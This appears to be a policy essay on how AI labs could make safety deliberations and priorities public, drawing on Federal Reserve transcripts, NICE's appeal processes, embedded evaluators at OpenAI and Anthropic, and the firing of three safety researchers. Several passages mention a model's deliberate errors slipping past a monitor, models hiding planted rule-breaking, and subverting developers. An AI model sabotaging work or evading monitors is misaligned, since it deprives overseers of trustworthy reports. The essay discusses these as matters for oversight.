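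Some of the average fall in separate statements may also come from editing, because the Federal Reserve began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions. Comparing newcomers with veterans mostly avoids this problem. As a check, the researchers also treated the change as if it had happened in 1990, and they found hardly any significant effects.

Hansen and colleagues weighed better preparation against conformity by measuring members' influence, meaning how well the topics one member raised predicted what others discussed later in the same meeting or in the next. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, whose agreement mattered most. The size of the increase depended on the method, but the researchers concluded that publication had improved preparation at least as much as it had encouraged conformity.

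That conclusion is plausible but doesn't settle whether the committee decided better. Colleagues may copy a member who is wrong, and the influence measure doesn't test whether interest rates were closer to what the economy needed. Transcripts also don't record what members said elsewhere. Greenspan, for example, used to visit governors individually before meetings to explain his views. These visits probably don't account for the results, which became stronger when the researchers left out the governors. But a committee that dislikes publication could still move its most useful arguments into private conversations.

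### Publishing the reasons but not the meeting

An organisation can also keep its meetings private and publish a careful explanation afterwards. In experiments reported in the journal Governance in 2014, the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues studied how people react to this. Participants read about representatives making a decision in a school. The descriptions varied in how much they revealed about the process and whether the decision-makers gave reasons afterwards.

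People were more willing to accept the procedure when decision-makers justified a decision they had made behind closed doors. Opening the process increased acceptance more than this only when the people involved behaved much as theorists of democratic deliberation would like. In an earlier experiment on priorities in public health care, de Fine Licht found that openness could also make people view a decision more negatively. That may be relevant to safety priorities, because setting them also means leaving some serious problems for later.

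*Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) extends the argument to government bodies that use AI to make decisions. It recommends that these bodies publish their reasons and say who is accountable, but not open up the whole process. Full openness would include the discussions among the officials who set the system's goals and the programmers who build it, as well as the code.

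They argue that an audience makes it harder for people to change their minds or ask questions that might sound stupid. Such questions are especially useful with AI because the subject is so complicated. Most of the public would also struggle to find what matters in so much material. One of their examples is a comedy sketch in which an official tells a claimant only "Computer says no." The claimant needs a better answer, but seeing an incomprehensible algorithm on the official's screen wouldn't provide one.

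The paper is a theoretical argument and reports no new experiment. It's mainly about public bodies, though de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht think the general argument should also apply to private uses of AI. A lab's choice of safety priorities is fairly similar to the paper's goal-setting stage, where officials decide how to weigh competing aims. A release decision is less similar, because the lab is deciding about an AI system instead of using one to decide about people.

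The experiments and the 2020 paper are both about perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision or the process behind it. A survey of readers can't establish legitimacy in Lazar's sense, because a decision's popularity doesn't show whether it is legitimate.

Participants in the experiments can't tell whether the reasons they are given are the ones that settled the decision, and the public usually can't tell this about a lab's published reasons either. The experiments therefore give labs a good reason to explain their decisions, but they don't show that outsiders can safely do without a record of the deliberation.

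### What this means for a lab's safety meetings

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on releases but doesn't decide them. Hansen and colleagues describe the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee of the 1990s in similar terms, as rather like a group of advisers to Greenspan. If OpenAI announced that it would publish transcripts of the Safety Advisory Group's meetings, members would probably arrive with more data and ask fewer awkward questions. That could be a serious loss, because a naive question about how a test worked may be the quickest way to discover that the test didn't work.

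A lab could publish the written assessments that people bring to a meeting and keep the conversation private. This might preserve much of the benefit, because publication at the Federal Reserve seems to have improved preparation but made the live discussion less open. However, the Fed published everything, so we can't tell from its experience whether members would have prepared as carefully if they had expected only part of the record to come out. Its five-year delay would also be awkward for a lab, because many models would be obsolete before the public could read why the lab had released them.

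The biggest difficulty with applying Prat's model is that a lab may never learn whether a warning was right. If the lab listens to the adviser and shelves its AI model, no one can observe whether releasing it would have caused the predicted harm. The adviser in the invented example would be left with a 36% reputation despite possibly having prevented a disaster. Labs could reduce this problem by asking advisers for predictions that can be checked sooner, such as whether outside testers will get around a particular safeguard within a month.

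It's also hard to say which way publicity would push a lab's advisers. Outsiders notice a harmful release much more than an unnecessary delay, so after several public incidents, advisers might be more comfortable calling a release unsafe. In some economic models, experts exaggerate instead of conforming. Hansen and colleagues explain that experts who have a good idea of their own ability may overstate their views to look confident.

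Commercial pressure further weakens the comparison with the Federal Reserve. Greenspan couldn't simply dismiss a colleague who disagreed with him, because a full term for a governor is 14 years and regional bank presidents answer to their own boards. A lab can dismiss a safety researcher, and many employees own shares that could gain value from a successful launch. Confidentiality may spare staff embarrassment in the newspapers, but their managers still hear their advice, so it doesn't protect them from a boss who wants to release the model.

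This kind of pressure seems to have existed at the Federal Reserve even when members thought their discussions were private. Lawrence Roos, a former president of its St. Louis bank, said in remarks published in 1987 that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tended to oppose the governors more moderately.

For an adviser in that position, publication could make it easier to speak. Someone who expects outsiders to read the record has a reason to put an objection in it, and managers have a reason to answer the objection properly. The Federal Reserve studies can't show how often this benefit would outweigh the loss of candour in a company with a product to sell. The answer probably depends on whether staff are more afraid of looking foolish in public or of displeasing the people who decide their pay.

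## What reasons should a lab give for its safety priorities?

A lab can keep its safety meetings private and still publish reasons for its priorities, but it has to decide what those reasons should contain. Health services have faced a similar problem for decades. They can't pay for every treatment that might help, so they have to turn some patients down and explain why. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin began developing the best-known account of how to do this fairly. They wrote about private American health insurers, so their account doesn't depend on the decision-maker being a government.

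### Accountability for reasonableness

Rid's *Justice and procedure* slightly adapts one of Daniels' examples, in which a health provider is considering an expensive new chemotherapy for people with advanced cancer. Early data suggest that about 60% of them would live two months longer. The money could do more good elsewhere, but these patients have no other options.

Daniels thinks a just health system protects people's opportunities in life. That principle excludes some decisions, such as refusing treatment because of a patient's race, but it doesn't say whether to give desperate patients a last chance or to help others more. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the provider can't wait for philosophers to find a more exact principle. Daniels and Sabin therefore ask for a process that people can accept as fair even when they dislike the result. They call it accountability for reasonableness,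 and it has four conditions:

- Publicity: the organisation makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that "fair-minded" people would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources. Such people look for terms of cooperation that they can justify to each other, as *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains.
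- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it.
- Enforcement: the organisation itself or a regulator makes sure that it meets the other three conditions.

A lab's safety staff could easily disagree in the same way. They may all want to prevent catastrophes but differ over whether to fund work that will probably help a little this year or work with a small chance of solving the whole problem. No formula settles that, so it's reasonable to ask for a fair process instead.

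### Gaps in the four conditions

Rid's main criticism is that the relevance condition is too vague. Daniels explains relevant reasons partly as those that fair-minded people accept, and fair-minded people partly as those who look for relevant reasons, which is circular. In the chemotherapy case, "this is their last chance" and "the money would help more people elsewhere" both seem relevant, so the condition gives no way to choose between them.

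Rid suggests a more modest reading that preserves much of the framework. The relevance condition removes the unjust options, and a fair procedure chooses among the rest. Vagueness then matters less, because the condition only has to exclude bad reasons. For a lab, it would probably exclude the reason "this team's work gets the best press coverage", but it would leave plenty of room to argue about how much priority to give interpretability.

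The conditions also don't clearly require consistency. A provider could pay for the chemotherapy from January to June and refuse it from July to December, giving a respectable reason each time. Rid would add a rule that each provider must treat similar cases similarly. Publication and appeals should catch some inconsistencies without such a rule, but only if somebody notices them.

Making reasons available may achieve little if nobody knows a decision has been made. Rid recommends active communication, such as newsletters and public events, and *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* holds that leaders must "push" their reasons out to the public. A lab that posted its priorities deep in a long system card would technically satisfy the publicity condition, but few people may see them there.

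Rid also objects that the people affected can appeal against a decision but have no part in making it. Daniels considers public involvement useful but doubts that anyone can properly represent the public in these decisions. Rid replies that imperfect representation is better than none. This seems right, although representation would be harder for a lab than for a local health service, because the people a lab's models might harm live all over the world.

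Rid's last proposed addition, a rule against conflicts of interest, matters most for labs. The framework has no such rule, so a decision-maker could use relevant reasons to defend whatever suits them. A lab that profits from launching models has a motive to favour safety work that helps it launch them sooner.

It is also unclear how much the framework improves decisions. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 studies that evaluated how health organisations set priorities. Twelve used accountability for reasonableness. Eleven of the 16 judged only the procedure, so they can show whether an organisation followed a fair process but not whether patients were better off. The framework gives a lab a good way to explain its priorities, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones.

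### Two kinds of reasons at NICE

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on how to treat patients and which treatments are worth the money. It publishes its reasons both when it chooses topics and when it issues final guidance, so it is a good comparison for a lab's priorities and release decisions.

At NICE, most new medicines go straight to an appraisal, but a prioritisation board chooses many of the other topics. A draft revision of NICE's manual (NICE, 2026) lists six criteria for these choices: the effect on budgets, the effect on services, the effect on patients, the quality of the evidence, health inequalities and environmental sustainability. The criteria have no fixed weights, because a common but mild infection calls for different weights than a rare but devastating disease. Board members discuss the trade-offs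 and then vote. By March 2026, the board had made 236 decisions.

NICE publishes a few sentences of explanation for each decision. Its *Prioritisation board decisions 2026* (2026) explains, for example, that the board turned down a topic on penicillin allergy because other organisations were already producing guidance and a relevant trial would finish at the end of the year. The board might reconsider after that. It turned down an AI system for finding blood clots with ultrasound because the evidence showed that the current version wasn't accurate enough. A disappointed researcher or company can learn from even these short explanations what would have to change.

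The board's explanations don't show how it weighed its criteria. None of the 15 from meetings between January and early April mentions health inequalities or the environment, so readers can't tell whether the board considered them unimportant in those cases or forgot about them.

Anyone with an interest in a topic decision has 20 working days to ask NICE to clarify it. NICE doesn't usually reopen the decision unless there was a factual error or there is substantial new information. It received seven requests between December 2025 and April 2026, according to its *Report on prioritisation activity* (2026). In one, someone asked why NICE had selected the diabetes drug tirzepatide for a full appraisal in children and young people but not a similar drug, semaglutide. The board agreed that its reason for not selecting semaglutide applied to both drugs and reversed its decision on tirzepatide.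 This is the kind of inconsistency that worried Rid, and NICE corrected it because its reasons were public and someone compared them.

People have much stronger rights when NICE issues final guidance on a treatment. In June 2025 NICE rejected lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, as too expensive for its modest benefits. The manufacturer, Eisai, appealed, and a panel heard the case in public in January 2026. One dispute was over the cost of giving the drug by infusion. NHS England, which runs the health service, had explained its estimate of that cost only four working days before the NICE committee's last meeting, and Eisai later found errors in the explanation.

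NICE's representatives told the panel that neither side's estimate would have made the drug good value. NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) records that the panel still upheld this part of the appeal, because Eisai should have had time to answer evidence that had decisively influenced the committee. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reports that the panel also found the committee's estimate of the effect on carers unreasonable. The committee had to reconsider both points. Marshall's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reports that by late July the committee had met again and Eisai was in talks with NICE.

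| | Choosing a topic | Final guidance on a treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | A few sentences | The evidence and the committee's reasoning; about four pages on lecanemab's infusion costs alone |
| Who can challenge it | Any stakeholder | Consultees, such as the manufacturer, national patient groups and professional bodies |
| Time limit | 20 working days | 15 working days |
| Grounds | A request for explanation; NICE rarely reopens the decision | Unfair process, NICE exceeding its powers, or a recommendation that the evidence can't reasonably support |
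| New evidence | Can reopen a rejected topic, after six months | The appeal panel won't consider it, but NICE may review the guidance |
| Who answers | NICE | A panel drawn from people approved by the health secretary |

It makes sense to treat the stages somewhat differently. Final guidance can deny a drug to identifiable patients, while rejecting a topic usually leaves treatment unchanged. Hearings are also expensive, and NICE would finish very little if everyone whose suggestion was rejected could demand one. American courts give agencies more freedom over their agendas for similar reasons.

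But a topic that NICE doesn't take up never reaches the stage where people have strong rights, and the boundary between stages can cause problems. In September 2026 NICE said it was withdrawing four appraisals of dapagliflozin and related diabetes drugs because a newer guideline covered them. NICE's *Faster alignment of technology appraisals with clinical guidelines* classes the withdrawals as a "routing decision", so nobody can appeal against them. A lab could similarly avoid explaining a delayed safeguard by calling the delay a change in research priorities.

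The draft manual would also make topic decisions slightly less open. NICE currently publishes its answers to requests for clarification, but under the draft it would send them only to whoever asked and publish only changed decisions. One recent answer explained what evidence NICE would probably need before taking up developmental language disorder, which would be useful to many people besides the person who asked.

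### Who should steer research?

Unlike NICE, which mostly chooses among existing treatments, a lab chooses among lines of research whose results nobody knows yet. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about who should make such choices.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists should choose their own problems. He compared them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever one person fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If everyone had to wait for instructions from a central authority, the group would be hardly more effective than the person in charge. Polanyi thought scientists already coordinate this way by reading one another's results and judging one another's work.

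Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) argues that scientists' own judgement isn't enough to set research priorities, because research affects everyone and scientists may overlook other people's needs. He calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what representatives of different points of view would choose after ideal deliberation. They would learn from experts what each line of research might achieve, and from one another who needs what, then revise their preferences and look for a fair division of resources. The agenda only has to match the result of such a discussion, however people actually set it. Kitcher doesn't want the public to vote on grants, because he thinks uninformed voting would be a bad way to run science.

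Nobody can hold his ideal discussion in practice, so anyone can claim that it would put their favourite research first. But outsiders can sensibly ask a lab whether well-informed people exposed to its models would divide the effort in roughly the same way.

Polanyi's argument supports labs less than it might seem to. He was defending scientists against central direction, and a lab's managers are a central authority. Managers who move 16 people from one team to another can't defend the move by appealing to researchers' freedom to follow their curiosity. Polanyi was also mainly concerned with the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake, while much of a lab's safety research exists to stop its products from hurting people.

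A reasonable compromise is to let outsiders' needs influence how much effort each danger gets, and let researchers choose most of the projects that address it. The lab would then publicly explain how it divides effort among dangers, but would not need to justify individual experiments.

### Dividing sixty researchers

Suppose a lab has 60 safety researchers. Thirty work on interpretability, 18 on preventing people from using its models to make biological weapons, and 12 on monitoring its AI agents. The lab expects to use ten times as many agents next year, and decides to move 16 people from interpretability to monitoring. Labs rarely publish how many people work on each safety problem, but this one could publish something like the following.

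| Item | Draft statement |
|---|---|
| Options considered | We considered keeping the present division, putting 20 people in each area, and moving 16 people from interpretability to monitoring. We also considered hiring 16 more people for monitoring and moving nobody. We could have afforded this, but chose to spend the money on computing power for our next model. |
| Criteria | How severe the harm could be; how soon our own models could cause it; how much extra staff could reduce the risk within a year; whether people outside the company could do the work instead. |
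| Allocation | Monitoring 28, biological misuse 18, interpretability 14. These 60 people are 6% of our 1,000 research and engineering staff. |
| Reasons for the lowest rank | Our best interpretability tool caught no more planted rule-breaking by agents than a simpler monitor did. Universities can also study interpretability on publicly available models, but can't monitor our agents. The cost of this choice is that if our models learn to hide their intentions from monitors, we will have fewer people working on an alternative. |
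| Events that would change it | We will reconsider within 30 days if a model hides more than half of its planted rule-breaking from our monitors, if outside testers get past our biological safeguards in under 20 hours, or if an interpretability tool clearly beats the simpler monitor. |
| What we are withholding | Biological test questions, known weaknesses in our monitors, and the staffing of individual projects. |

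The option of hiring more people is probably the most revealing part. NICE can't increase the health service's budget, so it can honestly say that money for one treatment comes at the expense of another. The lab, however, chose to have only 60 safety researchers. Under the relevance condition, a good reason for dividing 60 people a certain way isn't necessarily a good reason for having only 60. The lab's investors might accept that a new model needs the money, but someone whose hospital could suffer a cyberattack by a badly monitored agent might not. An honest statement has to let people dispute the number of researchers as well as how the lab assigns them.

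Readers can also check whether the lab applies its reasons consistently. Interpretability ranks lowest partly because outsiders can do it, but governments and universities also study biological threats, so a reader could ask why that reason counts only against interpretability. The lab might answer that only its own staff can test its biological safeguards thoroughly. That would be a good answer if it were true, but in writing it down the lab might discover that some of its biological work doesn't fit that description. The tirzepatide correction began with a very similar question.

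The lab could handle revisions and appeals as NICE does at its topic stage. Anyone could ask for clarification within 20 working days, and the lab would publish its answer within another 20. It would change the allocation only if the question revealed an error, an inconsistency or important new evidence. NICE waits six months before it reconsiders a rejected topic, which would be too long for a lab that may launch several models in that time. A full hearing like Eisai's would usually be excessive, since no outsider has a right to have a particular researcher work on their problem.

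Someone other than the team that wrote the statement must enforce it. An embedded assessor could compare the published numbers with staff records in, say, March and September, and check that the lab reconsidered its priorities when one of the listed events happened. To address Rid's concern about conflicts of interest, the lab should also exclude executives from the final allocation decision if their bonuses depend on the next launch, or at least disclose that they took part.

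### Objections to publishing it

Research is unpredictable, so a lab's reasons for its safety priorities may look foolish within a year. Polanyi recalled that in January 1945, someone on a BBC radio programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what practical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Since they couldn't foresee an application that was almost finished, perhaps nobody should ask a lab to predict which safety research will prove useful.

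But the lab has to divide its staff anyway, and it does so based on some expectation. In the statement, it only has to write down that expectation and name the evidence that would change it. Unpredictability is a good reason to review the allocation often and to let some researchers, perhaps six of the 60, work on whatever they like, but it doesn't justify keeping the reasons for the allocation private. The story is also uncomfortable for labs because the application that Polanyi and Russell failed to foresee was a weapon.

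Rivals might learn a little from the statement. They would know that 28 people monitor agents, which they could partly guess from job advertisements and published papers, but not how the monitors work. If a competitor responded by improving its own monitoring, the public would benefit. Attackers are a more serious concern, because they could infer from a low number which danger a lab has neglected. The lab can reduce this risk by rounding its figures or delaying publication until it has fixed an urgent weakness. But if the figures show that almost nobody is working on a serious danger, the lab's customers and regulators probably need to know.

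The objection that statements become public relations is harder to answer. A communications department could turn the draft into two pages about the company's deep commitment to all three areas. Even an organisation with good intentions can leave its reasons vague. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* found that a programme to reduce medical waiting times in Ontario tried to base its decisions on justifiable factors, including scientific evidence, but never spelled out those factors or made sure it applied them consistently.

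The draft avoids this mainly by including things that a publicist would remove, such as the rejected option of hiring more people and what the lab loses by ranking interpretability last. It also contains numbers that somebody can check, whereas outsiders couldn't check the number in OpenAI's superalignment promise. Each new statement should therefore begin with the previous allocation, what happened to it, and why. A determined lab could still invent its reasons, but the invention would be harder to keep up from year to year and easier for staff to recognise.

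A lab doesn't need to publish reasons for small choices, such as moving two people from interpretability to monitoring for a month. NICE's draft manual similarly lets some small and medium updates to guidelines bypass the board. NICE still informs the board every three months of new topics and updates that skip the normal process, so that the board can see the whole programme.

A lab could publish reasons only when it adds or drops an area, changes the ranking, or moves more than a tenth of its safety staff, which here means more than six people. It would have to count moves over a whole year. Otherwise it could move the same total of 16 people without giving reasons, by transferring two every month from January to August.

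## What may a lab withhold, and who should decide?

The imaginary lab that moved 16 researchers to monitoring left its biological test questions and the known weaknesses in its monitors out of its statement, and few people would object to that. It also left out the staffing of individual projects, which is harder to justify as a safety measure. The lab made all these choices itself. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with outside evaluators over who should make such choices, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling its secrets.

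### Five grounds for secrecy

The best reason to withhold information is that it would help someone do harm. A lab shouldn't publish its model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus, or a working attack on software that hasn't been fixed. But this reason doesn't justify withholding test results. OpenAI published Astra's scores on its biology tests along with the thresholds, and a score of 56% doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Labs can also safely describe most software attacks once the flaws they exploit are fixed.

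Security covers information that would help people steal a model's weights or get past a lab's defences. Labs also train models on text from the internet, so a detailed public description of a test might help a later model recognise it. That's a good reason to keep the exact scenarios private, but a poor reason to hide how well a safeguard works. For example, OpenAI disclosed that a monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors in one test, which is important for customers to know and not much help to an attacker.

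Trade secrets are more difficult. American law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training methods and model designs usually qualify, but some of the same information matters for safety. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes discussions at AI companies last summer about models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Such a design might be commercially valuable, but it would make the model harder to monitor. A lab could keep the design secret and still disclose how much of the model's reasoning people can read, and whether that has fallen since the last model.

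Legal exposure justifies only limited secrecy. Labs have to protect customers' personal data, and they can keep legal advice confidential. Attorney-client privilege covers what an engineer told the company's lawyer about an incident, but not the facts of the incident. However, an honest report can become evidence, as when California cited OpenAI's admissions in court. A lab that fears this may investigate less or write less down. American aviation regulators reduce a similar fear by limiting penalties rather than keeping the facts secret. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and NASA publishes many of the reports without names.

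Embarrassment is almost never a good reason for a lab to withhold information, except perhaps the name of a junior employee who made a mistake. It is probably still a common motive, and a lab can often hide it by calling an unflattering fact a trade secret or a security risk.

| Ground | What it can cover | What the lab can usually still publish | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous detail | Weapon recipes, working attacks, prompts that defeat safeguards | Scores, thresholds, the decision and its reasons | For software, usually after a repair; for weapons, perhaps never |
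| Security | Defences around model weights, exact test scenarios, gaps in monitors | How often safeguards fail, and what the lab did about it | When the lab closes the gap or retires the test |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, model design | Any effect of the design on safety | When rivals know it or it becomes obsolete |
| Legal exposure | Legal advice, customers' data | What happened in an incident | Rarely for advice and personal data |
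| Embarrassment | Names of junior staff | Everything else | – |

A lab can often publish a reason when it can't publish the evidence. For example, it could say "We delayed the launch because testers got past our biological safeguards in 14 hours" without revealing how they did it. Occasionally, publishing the reason would itself be dangerous, for example if it would identify a bank whose systems the model had learned to break into. The lab could then say that it is withholding the reason and name a date by which it will reconsider.

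Readers who get a reason without the evidence have to take the lab's word for it, unless someone they trust has seen the evidence. That's the main argument for embedded assessors, but it holds only if the lab can't edit the assessors' reports.

### The argument over editing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies reportedly feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. Proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at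 one lab from working at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it didn't want approval over the full text, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Most technology companies have similar contracts with their suppliers, but those suppliers don't usually report to the public on whether the company is dangerous.

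A lab can influence a report without censoring it, as happened when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but they ended up spending six days there over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh process would discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

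That admission supports Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. A contract that forbids editing doesn't remove this pressure if the lab can decline to renew it. In September evaluators published their own minimum conditions, signed by more than 200 researchers, which include control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

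METR had already tried a narrower way to check redactions. METR (2025) reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) again saw the full text and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its published justification was convincing. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it could read five passages that the public couldn't, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Reviews like these take few resources, and they let readers rely on someone other than the lab to judge whether a redaction is harmless.

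To prevent leaks, METR (2026) says it allows access to most of its services only from approved devices and lets researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Those measures should help against hackers and carelessness. They help less if an evaluator remembers something valuable and then goes to work for a competitor, which is what the labs reportedly feared.

### Apollo's terms and METR's terms

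On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within narrow categories, and that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

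OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Mowshowitz, on thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

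The terms are stricter about conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a test to meet a deadline, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule is a reasonable protection against rumours, but people often learn about the deliberation behind a decision from such remarks. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo may suggest names.

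| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for particular models and periods | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams |
| What the lab can keep back | Anything, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture |
| Talking to staff | People OpenAI approves | Staff encouraged to share information |
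| Publication | Two reports | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices |
| Redactions | At OpenAI's request; Apollo can explain their effect | In narrow categories; METR can publicly dispute them |

Critics compared OpenAI's programme with Sam Altman's promise in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees properly. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that OpenAI can also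 approve the individual assessors in many cases.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask OpenAI for a statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing important safety claims. In its announcement, which ITPro quotes, OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September.

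The critics are clearly right about the wording of Altman's promise. The assessors need permission to talk to most employees and can't read the company's messages, restrictions that would be unusual for an employee. The limited assessments could still be valuable, because a small team can investigate four claims more thoroughly in four months than it could investigate a whole company. But assessors with a fixed list of claims are less likely to find problems outside it. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. A follow-up planned for early 2027 would give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions.

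Anthropic's terms are better for the public, though only METR has them. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. An intermediate tier would let evaluators publish without permission but see less than METR does. Even METR can't examine model architecture, which could matter a lot if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators keep permanently in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

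### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, whom METR had contracted to help with the investigation. Security staff looked at their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI had opened a leak inquiry after The Information published a story about Astra's design on 1 September. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

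OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), called the matter a "breach of trust". A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also claims the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

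The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared, which asked labs not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

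Outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers have good reasons not to discuss dismissals in public, including dismissed employees' privacy, but privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI wouldn't tell the researchers themselves. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. OpenAI could describe the alleged breach to them without repeating the secret, or let an independent reviewer see the evidence.

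Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, its remaining staff need to know which rule those three broke. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to third parties. An embedded assessor relies on such staff to point out which records to ask for. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and writing that rule would be an easy way to show it.

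The law protects employees who talk to government much better than those who talk to evaluators. SB 53's protection for safety staff covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to METR or any other outside evaluator. An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Federal trade-secret law similarly gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who tells an outside researcher.

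Warning a manager that a planned model will be hard to monitor might not qualify either, unless the employee could reasonably believe that it created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to breaches of its own rules, can even protect people who go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that a breach puts the public in imminent danger.

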